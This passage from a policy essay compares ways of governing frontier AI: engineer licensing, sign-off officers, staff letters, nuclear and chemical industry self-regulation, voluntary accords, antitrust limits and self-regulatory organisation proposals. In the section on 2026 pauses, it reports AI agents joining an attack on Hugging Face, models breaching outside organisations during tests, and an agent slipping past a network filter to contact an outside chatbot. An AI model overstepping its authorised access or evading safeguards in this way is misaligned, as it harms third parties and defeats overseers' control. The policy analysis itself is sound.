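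The company could also give the work to an AI system. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. This is Anthropic's own figure, and it measures code rather than the share of decisions Claude made. Delegating work to AI makes licensing by task much harder, because an AI system has no career to lose and a licensed engineer may have only skimmed the code it wrote.

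| Who takes over the work | Whose licence is at stake |
|---|---|
| Another licensed engineer | The replacement's, if a clear rule forbids the release; nobody's, if competent engineers could disagree |
| An unlicensed employee | Nobody's, though the company breaks the law if the statute reserves the task for licensed engineers |
| An AI system | That of whoever must approve its work, if the statute names someone; otherwise nobody's |

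Sharma's partial answer is to hold whoever gives final approval to an AI product responsible for all of it, a principle she takes from civil engineering. In 1981 two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. The engineer in charge argued that others had been responsible for parts of the design, but the American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee decided that the engineer whose seal approves a design is responsible for all of it. Applying this rule to AI would keep a person responsible however much of the code an AI system wrote. It also suggests that the law needs to license fewer people than Sharma proposes, since responsibility would rest mainly with those who give final approval.

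### Codes and a licensing exam in software

Software engineers have had codes of ethics for decades without becoming a licensed profession in most places. Kremer explains in *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues* that professional associations once used such codes partly to persuade the public that they deserved to regulate themselves, and relied on ethics review boards to deter misconduct. ACM's current *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* has a gentler stated purpose, to "inspire and guide" computing professionals. The *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, which ACM wrote with the IEEE Computer Society, adds detailed clauses because broad aspirations can become "high sounding but empty" without them.

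McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, found no sign that reading the ACM code changes what people decide. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers how they would respond to 11 ethical dilemmas. Half saw the code first, while the others were told only that ethics matter, and the two groups' answers did not differ significantly (NC State, 2018).

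The participants in the experiment faced imaginary dilemmas, and nobody would have punished them for ignoring the code. The experiment therefore tested the code only as a document, and its results are weak evidence about a code backed by a licence. Mittelstadt cites a broader analysis of earlier research, which found that the mere existence of a code has no discernible effect. A code reduces unethical behaviour only when an organisation makes it part of its culture and actively enforces it. This is consistent with Sharma's insistence on penalties, but it also means the employer's culture matters.

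Engineers who recognise wrongdoing may still be unable to stop it. Volkswagen's software detected when an inspector was testing a car and reduced its emissions during the test. According to NSPE (2024), some engineers objected, but nothing changed until the company was exposed, which led to fines in the billions. The engineers who objected knew without a code that cheating an inspection was wrong, but they needed someone outside the company to act on their objection.

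The United States has also tried licensing software engineers, beginning with Texas in 1998. The ACM opposed the idea the following year, arguing that the field's knowledge was too immature for a licence to assure the public of anything. In 2013 the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes exams for state licensing boards, introduced one for software engineers. Its sponsors included NSPE, the Texas board and two IEEE bodies. Only 81 candidates had taken the exam over five sittings when NCEES decided to end it after April 2019.

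NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that 15 people took the software engineering licensing exam for the first time in April 2017, compared with 317 for chemical engineering. An NCEES official explained that it is hard to attract candidates if state boards do not regulate the occupation. The exam's failure therefore shows that few software engineers wanted a licence they could work without, not that a compulsory licence would fail.

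Other kinds of engineering are also licensed less uniformly than Sharma's comparison suggests. Most American states exempt engineers who design products as employees of a manufacturer, so the people who design a car or a phone may not need a licence, although plans for a public building typically need a licensed engineer's seal. AI developers look more like the exempt group, because they work on a company's product rather than selling their judgement to a client. Congress could decide that frontier AI is too dangerous for such an exemption, but that would depart from ordinary engineering practice.

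### Licensing only the people who approve a release

A narrower law could ban the release of a frontier model until a licensed safety officer had signed off its evaluations. The regulator would assess perhaps a few dozen people instead of defining "AI engineering" and licensing thousands. Developers could no longer avoid the requirement by handing the code to an unlicensed employee or an AI system, because the release would still need the officer's signature.

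European medicines law already has a similar role. A drug manufacturer must have a "qualified person", who certifies that each batch complies with the law and the drug's approved specification before the company can sell it. Replacing a qualified person who refuses to certify a bad batch achieves little, because the successor has to apply the same specification. Frontier AI has no comparable specification. If officers had to decide for themselves whether a model was "safe enough", a company could look for a lenient officer, as it could for a lenient engineer.

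Several rules would make this kind of shopping harder:

- The officer must report any refusal to the regulator, with reasons, and a second officer who signs must explain why the first was wrong.
- The company needs the regulator's consent to dismiss an officer within a set period after a refusal.
- The officer may not hold shares in the company or receive a bonus that depends on a release.
- Internal use and dangerous tests need a signature too.

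California has already adopted part of the first idea in its frontier AI law, which protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. The law does not make the company wait for their approval, however.

A licensed officer still depends on colleagues for evidence. If a team withholds an alarming test result, the officer may sign off in good faith and then take the blame for a decision that executives effectively made. Mittelstadt worries about individuals being blamed in this way for the failures of organisations. The law should therefore penalise the company and its executives for misleading an officer, and give the regulator direct access to the evidence. Outside auditors would be more independent of the company, though how independent depends on who chooses and pays them.

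Officers with these powers would have some features of a profession, such as controlled entry and a personal duty to the public. But the statute would give them their power to refuse, and a regulator would have to supply much of the standard they apply. The scheme is useful as an addition to government regulation but would replace it poorly.

### When AI staff act together

Staff can put pressure on an employer without a professional licence. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman returned within days. The threat worked because OpenAI could not replace nearly everyone at once. But employees won't necessarily use this power to make a company more cautious. OpenAI's board had a legal duty to put the company's mission ahead of profit,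 and many employees stood to gain from a planned share sale.

Concessions won by employees can also be temporary. Google declined to renew a Pentagon contract in 2018 after employees protested, and Mittelstadt took some hope from such protests. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. A few months later the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 Google DeepMind staff in London were trying to unionise, partly over defence work. A union can bargain and strike, but it answers to its members and has no special duty to the public.

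Former employees have also used the courts. In April 2025, twelve from OpenAI asked a federal court to consider their objections to the company's plan to end its non-profit parent's control. OpenAI announced in May that the non-profit would stay in control, but it credited civic leaders and talks with two state attorneys general, so the former employees' influence is hard to judge.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest joint statement by AI staff, came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. An early version had 1,171 signatories,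 and Willison, a software developer and blogger, later counted 1,324.

The letter does not demand a pause. Fortune (2026) calls its language careful and slightly vague, and suggests that its authors may have had the regulatory climate in mind, since the government had recently forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Signatories did not have to agree on a remedy. In comments quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

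The letter had support from company leaders and was not a revolt against employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment. The signatories did not promise to stop work if the government ignored them. The letter is therefore good evidence that many developers share a concern about the public, which a profession would need, but weak evidence that they would make personal sacrifices for it.

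A letter can still do things that a licence cannot. The signatories mainly worry about a race in which no company wants to slow down alone, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also describes. An engineer who refuses to work on a model, with or without a licence, does nothing to slow the company's rivals. In a letter, developers can ask a government to restrain all the companies, and American antitrust law generally allows competitors to make such a request together. Developers at each company can also see from the letter that their counterparts elsewhere share the worry. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, signed partly for that reason, and wants the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government steps in.

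A licence, however, can bind people who would never sign a letter. It can attach a penalty to an individual's specific decision, and it remains in force after public attention moves on. A legal requirement for a human signature would also remain effective longer than threats to resign as AI systems take over more of the work. The OpenAI staff won in 2023 because the company needed them, and the automation that the signatories of the 2026 letter fear would make the next such threat much easier to ignore.

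## Voluntary industry bodies and promises

The developers who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to help slow a race that no company wants to quit on its own. Their employers could also restrain one another without a law, through an industry body or a joint public promise, but only if a company would lose something significant by ignoring the rules or withdrawing.

### Why rivals might restrain one another

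An accident at one company can damage the reputation of its whole industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox described this shared reputation as a kind of commons, which any member can spoil for the rest. A careful company therefore has a selfish reason to care how its rivals behave.

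Insurers and large customers can also insist on a common standard. American nuclear plants have an unusually direct financial link to one another, because federal law makes all reactor owners contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger with a low opinion of the government's nuclear inspectors, points out that the owners therefore insure one another.

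Companies may also fear that the government will impose worse rules. They might prefer a rule their own engineers helped write over one that Congress passes after a disaster.

Frontier developers share a reputation, and they all fear legislation. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, prompted a bill that would bind OpenAI's competitors as well as OpenAI. But no law makes AI developers pay for one another's accidents.

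### Why a company might break ranks

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between testing a model thoroughly and rushing it out. The numbers are invented to illustrate the incentives. Each company earns 10 if both move at the same speed. A company that rushes alone takes 4 from its rival. Each company that rushes also raises the risk of an accident, which reduces both companies' expected earnings by 3 each.

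| | B tests thoroughly | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests thoroughly** | A 10, B 10 | A 3, B 11 |
| **A rushes** | A 11, B 3 | A 4, B 4 |

Whatever B does, A earns 1 more by rushing (11 instead of 10, or 4 instead of 3), and the same is true for B. Both therefore rush and earn 4, although each would have earned 10 if neither had rushed. A company deciding whether to rush counts its own loss from a possible accident but ignores its rival's. The table does not include bystanders' losses.

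A penalty of more than 1 would make thorough testing the better choice if every breach were caught. If inspectors catch only one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed 4. A company that would lose more than 4 from an accident caused by its own haste will test thoroughly even without a penalty. King and Lenox give the chemical company Du Pont as an example of a firm so exposed to its industry's reputation that it would join a safety programme even if other firms did not do their share.

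Repetition can also help. Suppose A and B face the same choice every year, and B rushes every year after A first breaks its promise. By breaking it, A gains 1 once and loses 6 in each later year. This can be enough to sustain the promise without a formal penalty, provided that B can see what A did and A cares about the later years. Both conditions may fail in frontier AI, because outsiders can't see much of the testing, and a company that expects whoever automates AI research first to stay ahead permanently has little reason to worry about what its rivals do afterwards.

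### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Later that year the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that sets safety standards and inspects plants against them. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which it wrote with the statutory regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant has always belonged to INPO. It now has 22 members and spends about $110 million a year, mostly from their dues.

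INPO evaluates each plant roughly every two years. The largest reviews involve 18 to 25 experts, including staff from other companies' plants. They examine everything from maintenance to management, using standards that often go beyond the law, and watch operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5, and the company's chief executive hears the results in person.

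In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees described a closed annual meeting at which INPO's president showed chief executives how each of their companies had scored. An executive with a bad plant had to face peers who knew that an accident there could ruin them all. INPO's 2026 account still mentions an annual conference for chief executives and accountability between peers, but it treats each plant's evaluation details as private, so the practice may have changed.

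A poor score also raises a plant's insurance premiums, because INPO sends its reports to the industry's mutual insurer. Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make membership voluntary only in theory. If a member still does not respond, INPO can take the problem to the company's board and eventually suspend its membership.

INPO did not have this authority from the start. According to a presentation at CSIS, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and the industry responded with a review by senior executives that gave it more power. INPO used that power after the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. It blamed the owner's senior managers in a scathing assessment, and the company's president and chairman left the following year.

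The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant, stands behind the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). When INPO's inspectors find a breach of federal rules, INPO tells the company to report it, and makes sure the NRC learns of it if the company does not. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

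American nuclear plants have become more reliable since 1979, and unplanned shutdowns are much rarer. INPO understandably takes some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners earn more when a plant runs without interruption. Both INPO and NRC inspectors missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The next year, INPO began special visits to look for this sort of corrosion.

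### Chemicals: a programme without penalties

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, launched Responsible Care in October 1989. Every member had to adopt its ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to organise but set no targets. One required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox observe that a company could comply by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices.

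Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association said it would remove members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled anyone by the time of the study.

Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective-action problems in Responsible Care. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three of them. Poor performers may join to hide among better companies (adverse selection), members may adopt a standard on paper without doing the work (moral hazard), and companies may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding). The programme's supporters hoped that peer pressure, new values and shared know-how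 would overcome these problems.

King and Lenox tested that hope with the emissions that factories must report to the US government:

1. They collected figures for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. In 1990, 130 of the companies belonged to the programme, rising to 160 by 1996.
2. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers a duty to report. One pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit counts as much as 5,000 pounds of a chemical with a 5,000-pound limit.
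3. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a factory of a given size would normally emit, and measured how far each factory was above or below that level.
4. They compared how quickly members and non-members improved, allowing for such factors as size and existing pollution.

Members tended to be larger, better known and more polluting than other companies in the same branch. This fits the worry about adverse selection, though a heavily polluting company may also join because it has the most to learn. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their branches. After 1990 the rest of the industry cut its emissions faster, while members kept to about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it.

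These results are good evidence that Responsible Care did not make its members reduce pollution faster, but much weaker evidence that it slowed them down. When King and Lenox used a model that compares each company or factory with itself over time, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. Such a model can estimate the effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than nonmembers. Pollution by the whole industry, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade.

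The programme covered accidents as well as emissions. Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants but had fewer accidents. Companies may have followed the codes that protected themselves and neglected the others, since an explosion destroys a company's own property while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on its neighbours.

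The industry later strengthened the scheme. It responded to the research by citing a new management system and a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use outside pressure to discipline members and often have third parties check compliance.

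### What INPO had and Responsible Care lacked

Both bodies arose from a disaster and wrote detailed standards. Four features of INPO change the incentives in the payoff table:

- people from outside the company inspect it;
- the inspection ends in a score that chief executives can compare with past results and with a common standard;
- a bad score raises costs and can threaten executives' jobs;
- a regulator can close a plant if the industry's own pressure fails.

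James Ellis, a former head of INPO, also cites its single-minded focus on nuclear safety and its independence from its members. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, whereas the chemical association began as a defence against regulation that would harm the industry. The association could protect its members by improving the industry's image without reducing pollution.

Other advantages of INPO are harder to copy. It has few members, and for much of its history regulation limited competition between them, so a utility lost little by teaching another how to run a reactor safely. Because the two bodies differ in these other ways, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of penalties, but it suggests that an industry body works better when it has a regulator's backing than when it replaces the regulator. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered an INPO-like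 body for offshore drilling, but its co-chairman told Claims Journal (2010) that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation.

Staff speak frankly to INPO's inspectors because the reports stay within the industry. The drawback of this secrecy is that people who live near a plant cannot find out its score.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes reports on testing models and managing their risks, and has helped fund outside safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the Forum, but that it has no statutory authority,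 compulsory membership or government oversight. The Forum spreads know-how among its members as INPO does, but doesn't inspect or score them.

The White House Accord of September 2026 brought in xAI, which signed along with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The article does not list Microsoft or Amazon as signatories. The companies agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and use, to stop the models from getting into other systems in unintended ways, and to meet regularly to write standards.

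Unlike Responsible Care in the 1990s, the Accord asks for an external auditor. But Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the Accord neither sets up a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Six companies could hire six auditors who measure different things, and nobody could then tell which company was the worst.

| | INPO | Responsible Care, 1990s | Frontier Model Forum | White House Accord |
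|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a member | INPO staff and people from other plants | The member | Nobody on the Forum's behalf | The company's own team and an external auditor |
| Common score | Yes, 1 to 5 | No | No | No |
| Cost of falling short | Higher premiums, pressure on the board, suspension | Embarrassment; expulsion in theory | No formal penalty | No formal penalty |
| Regulator that can act on the findings | NRC | None within the programme | None | None within the Accord |

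Officials have since tried to set deadlines for the promises. At the December meeting, besides the deadlines for auditors and board reviews, the companies committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in *The Standard*, a Hong Kong newspaper. The government's new task force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its launch on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), which means by about the beginning of February. Outsiders will be able to check whether the companies have hired auditors and formed committees by then, but it will be harder to tell whether the auditors found anything, since the published commitments do not require the companies to release the results.

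The threat of legislation is also weaker than it could be. The Accord accepts that its measures may eventually belong in law, but President Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A company that believes him has less to fear from neglecting its promises, although the incoming Congress may give it other reasons to worry.

### Promises and pauses in 2026

Anthropic began the year with a written commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped it in a February policy revision. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In a statement quoted by Thomas, Anthropic said it no longer thought "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic could have kept its promise and risked falling behind, so Thomas goes too far in concluding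 that competition left it no choice, but the company's explanation closely matches the payoff table. Thomas says that OpenAI responded to the same pressure by spending less time testing models before release.

Several incidents came to light over the summer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part in the July attack on Hugging Face. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. Infosecurity Magazine now counts four such cases at Anthropic and reports that Meta has also disclosed an incident.

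The companies did slow down afterwards:

- OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says that it also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.
- Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
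- On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training slipped past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training and tool use for its most capable models.
- On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

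These decisions are evidence of self-restraint, because OpenAI and Anthropic gave up time in a race when no statute required them to. At least one also seems to have been a proper precaution rather than a reaction to harm, since OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public after its own tests found a fault.

Still, the companies paused training after incidents had already harmed bystanders and revealed the problem. The companies chose what to pause and when to resume, and outsiders had no agreed test for whether the fault was gone. By early December OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The public also hears mainly about the pauses that companies announce, and would probably never learn of a worrying test result that led to no pause.

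No one can tell, either, whether the companies paused out of conscience or fear of the government. By September the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies and a senator had opened his own inquiry into OpenAI. Government pressure helped INPO work, so its role here does not make the pauses worthless. But a company that slows down because of government scrutiny may speed up again once that scrutiny ends.

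Anthropic's decision to drop its general promise in February but still pause in August makes sense given the difference in cost. Stopping for a few weeks to repair a known fault is fairly cheap, and may even save money if it prevents another embarrassing breach. The old commitment could have required Anthropic to stop until adequate safeguards existed, while its competitors carried on. The record of 2026 supports trusting companies to pause voluntarily for short repairs after a visible failure, but gives little reason to expect a long, costly pause before a failure happens.

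### When an agreement to slow down may be illegal

If no company will accept a long pause alone, they could all agree to one, but American competition law makes that risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products looks much like a cartel's promise to restrict output. Companies that lose a private case pay three times the damage they caused, and the worst offences can send executives to prison.

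Regulators and courts have good reason to be suspicious of agreements among competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce exhaust pollution. The carmakers had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a shared problem. They settled without admitting guilt. A pact among AI companies could similarly protect the leaders from a faster newcomer, which would harm customers.

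Good intentions are a poor defence, as the National Society of Professional Engineers found when it lost its ban on competitive bidding. Encouragement from officials does not make an agreement lawful either. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had kept petrol prices up, the Supreme Court said that government employees who knew of the scheme and tacitly approved it could not give the companies immunity. The White House's support for the Accord would therefore not by itself protect the signatories if their regular meetings on standards led to an agreement about release dates.

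Much cooperation remains lawful. Each company may slow down on its own, and companies may usually share safety research or develop technical standards together if they do not use them to exclude rivals. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, although a favourable answer does not stop customers or state governments from suing. Enforcing a standard with penalties is legally harder. King and Lenox note that competition law often limits how far an industry can punish members who break a collective agreement, and Responsible Care had no such penalties.

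In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the developers wanted to escape liability and should not be allowed to, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. But a waiver for conversations sounds more like protection from competition law. Congress could grant that protection, letting companies discuss a pause, and still hold them liable for harm.

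A waiver would let two companies lawfully agree to test thoroughly, but each would still earn more by rushing unless someone could inspect them and impose a penalty. Thomas wants Congress to solve both the legal problem and the incentive problem by giving an industry body compulsory membership and enforceable rules under government supervision.

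## Industry bodies with legal force under a government supervisor

For more than eighty years, competing American stockbrokers have had a private body that writes and enforces many of their rules. Brokers must belong to it to stay in business, and a government agency can overrule it. Most proposals for a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) in frontier AI use this body as their model.

### How FINRA regulates stockbrokers

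When Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934, it left much of the daily policing to the stock exchanges. Four years later it let brokers who traded outside the exchanges form an association with similar powers. In 2007 that association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange and became the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit company. Thomas described the system in April 2026 and added detail in July in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). It has seven main parts:

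1. **Joining.** A firm that wants to trade securities for customers must join FINRA. A company looking for a stock exchange can choose among several sets of rules, but a brokerage has nowhere else to go.
2. **Paying.** Industry fees supply FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion, which is almost as large as the SEC's.
3. **Governing.** The board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A public governor may have no material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or recent one.
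4. **Writing rules.** FINRA files its proposed rules with the SEC. A minor change takes effect as soon as it appears, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A wholesale rewrite needs public comment and approval first, which often takes a few months.
5. **Examining.** FINRA's staff monitor firms, inspect them and investigate suspected breaches.
6. **Punishing.** FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently.
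7. **Appealing.** A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

Besides accepting or rejecting FINRA's rules, the SEC can add to them, delete parts of them or strike them out. Thomas says it seldom does so, but FINRA drafts its rules knowing that it could.

### An electricity supervisor that can order a standard but not write one

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets standards for the power grid. For decades its standards were voluntary. In August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had broken several of them. Two years later Congress made such standards compulsory, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

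FERC can approve a standard or send it back, and it can order NERC to propose one on a particular subject. In April 2013, rifle fire disabled 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. In March 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard for protecting such sites. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November.

But FERC cannot write a standard itself, and Thomas points out that it has no way to penalise NERC for an inadequate response. After power plants froze in a winter storm in February 2021, NERC wrote new cold-weather rules. FERC approved one set in February 2023 but told NERC to strengthen it, then approved the revision in June 2024 and asked for more changes.

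A frontier developer can release several new models in the time those two rounds took. Thomas would therefore give an AI supervisor the powers of both agencies. It could order the SRO to write a rule on a named subject by a fixed date, as FERC can, and issue its own rule if the SRO's rule fell short, as the SEC can. He thinks an SRO needs this threat because its members would otherwise do best to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop.

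### The proposals of 2026

Thomas suggested in April that Congress turn the Frontier Model Forum into a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). The idea reappeared in June in Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which calls the proposed body a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO). On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body like FINRA in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Three days later Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the administration. Thomas published a revised design at the end of July.

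| | Thomas, April | Google, June | Hassabis, July | Treasury-backed plan, July | Thomas, late July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Developers above set levels of computing, revenue or research spending | Developers of a frontier model (10²⁶ operations at first, a capability test later) | Any lab whose model reaches set scores on benchmarks | Not reported | American developers with a model at or above 10²⁶ operations |
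| **Supervisor** | A new agency | Perhaps Commerce, Treasury or Energy | Federal, but no agency named | SEC | A new body inside Commerce, built from its AI testing centre |
| **Board** | One seat per member, plus independent directors | Independent directors and industry representatives | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Industry has a say; seats not reported | Independents outnumber industry by two or three; members elect the industry seats |
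| **Funding** | Fees from developers | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear | A levy on companies that supply computing |
| **Power to stop a release** | SRO can block or suspend a model | None stated; developers attest that they followed their framework | Voluntary review up to 30 days before release, later a compulsory pass | Unclear | Compulsory pass, even for internal use; supervisor handles suspensions after release |
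| **Foreign and open-weight models** | Not addressed | Countries recognise each other's checks; open-weight models not addressed | Could cover both | Not reported | Foreign closed models need certification; supervisor keeps a register of cleared open-weight models |

Google's paper is the hardest to classify. It lists FINRA and NERC as precedents and describes such bodies as writing and enforcing binding rules. But at first the FARO would mainly receive confidential audit reports and developers' own statements that they had followed their published frameworks. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, calls the audits voluntary in his introduction to the paper. Until it could impose penalties, the FARO would resemble Responsible Care with outside auditors. Google also lists the American Medical Association as a precedent, although doctors need not belong to it and state medical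 boards issue their licences.

Hassabis goes further and would eventually require a frontier model to pass the tests before its developer could sell it in the United States. The industry body he proposes could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger became serious enough, but it would need an exemption from competition law to do so.

Between April and July, Thomas moved towards more public control. His first design gave each developer a board seat and let the Forum suspend models. His second gives independent members a majority on the board and leaves the most severe penalties to the supervisor. It also stops the SRO from deciding who counts as a frontier developer, because established members could define the term to suit themselves.

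The July design goes furthest in trying to cover open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Their developers may be abroad and have no reason to cooperate, so Thomas would put the duty on American companies that run the models for customers. These companies could use only models on the supervisor's register and would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not weakened the safeguards. The supervisor would test models for the register at public expense. Thomas concedes that this would reach businesses more easily than individuals, and a determined person could still download a banned model. That is a serious gap if individual attackers are the main worry, though a licensing agency would have the same one.

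### What became of the Treasury plan

In July the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it. Eastland and Cook report that its backers wanted to satisfy both banks, which sought protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and developers, which sought something more predictable than the measures the government had just used against Anthropic and OpenAI. Both industries would have helped set the standards. The plan left open what the regulator would test, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do in practice.

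The plan seems to have stalled. By early December the administration had announced no such regulator and had not said publicly whether it had rejected the idea or was still working on it. Bessent told a House committee in mid-September that officials had spent six months on a framework for AI, according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. But at the same hearing he warned against "regulatory capture" by the large labs, which he said would stop innovation. FedScoop reports that he also called for more open-source American models. His warning is consistent with the plan if he believes SEC supervision would prevent capture, but it makes it awkward to propose a regulator that the large labs fund and help to run.

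Two weeks later the White House chose the voluntary Accord instead. None of the congressional frontier-safety bills described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) creates an SRO. Most either give emergency powers to a cabinet secretary or call for a federal agency. In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked senators to let the government, "not AI companies", set enforceable standards. Representative Sara Jacobs said "No industry gets to police itself" when she released the outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her remark applies better to the Accord than to an SRO, which its supervisor can overrule, but the legislators whose votes an SRO would need may not care about the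 distinction.

In July, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outside testing and some body to set standards, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), but only Google has built its detailed plan on an SRO. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre in the Commerce Department. Anthropic's draft bill, described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, would let Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model. Amodei's outline of 30 November also includes government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams.

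### Why supporters prefer an SRO to an agency

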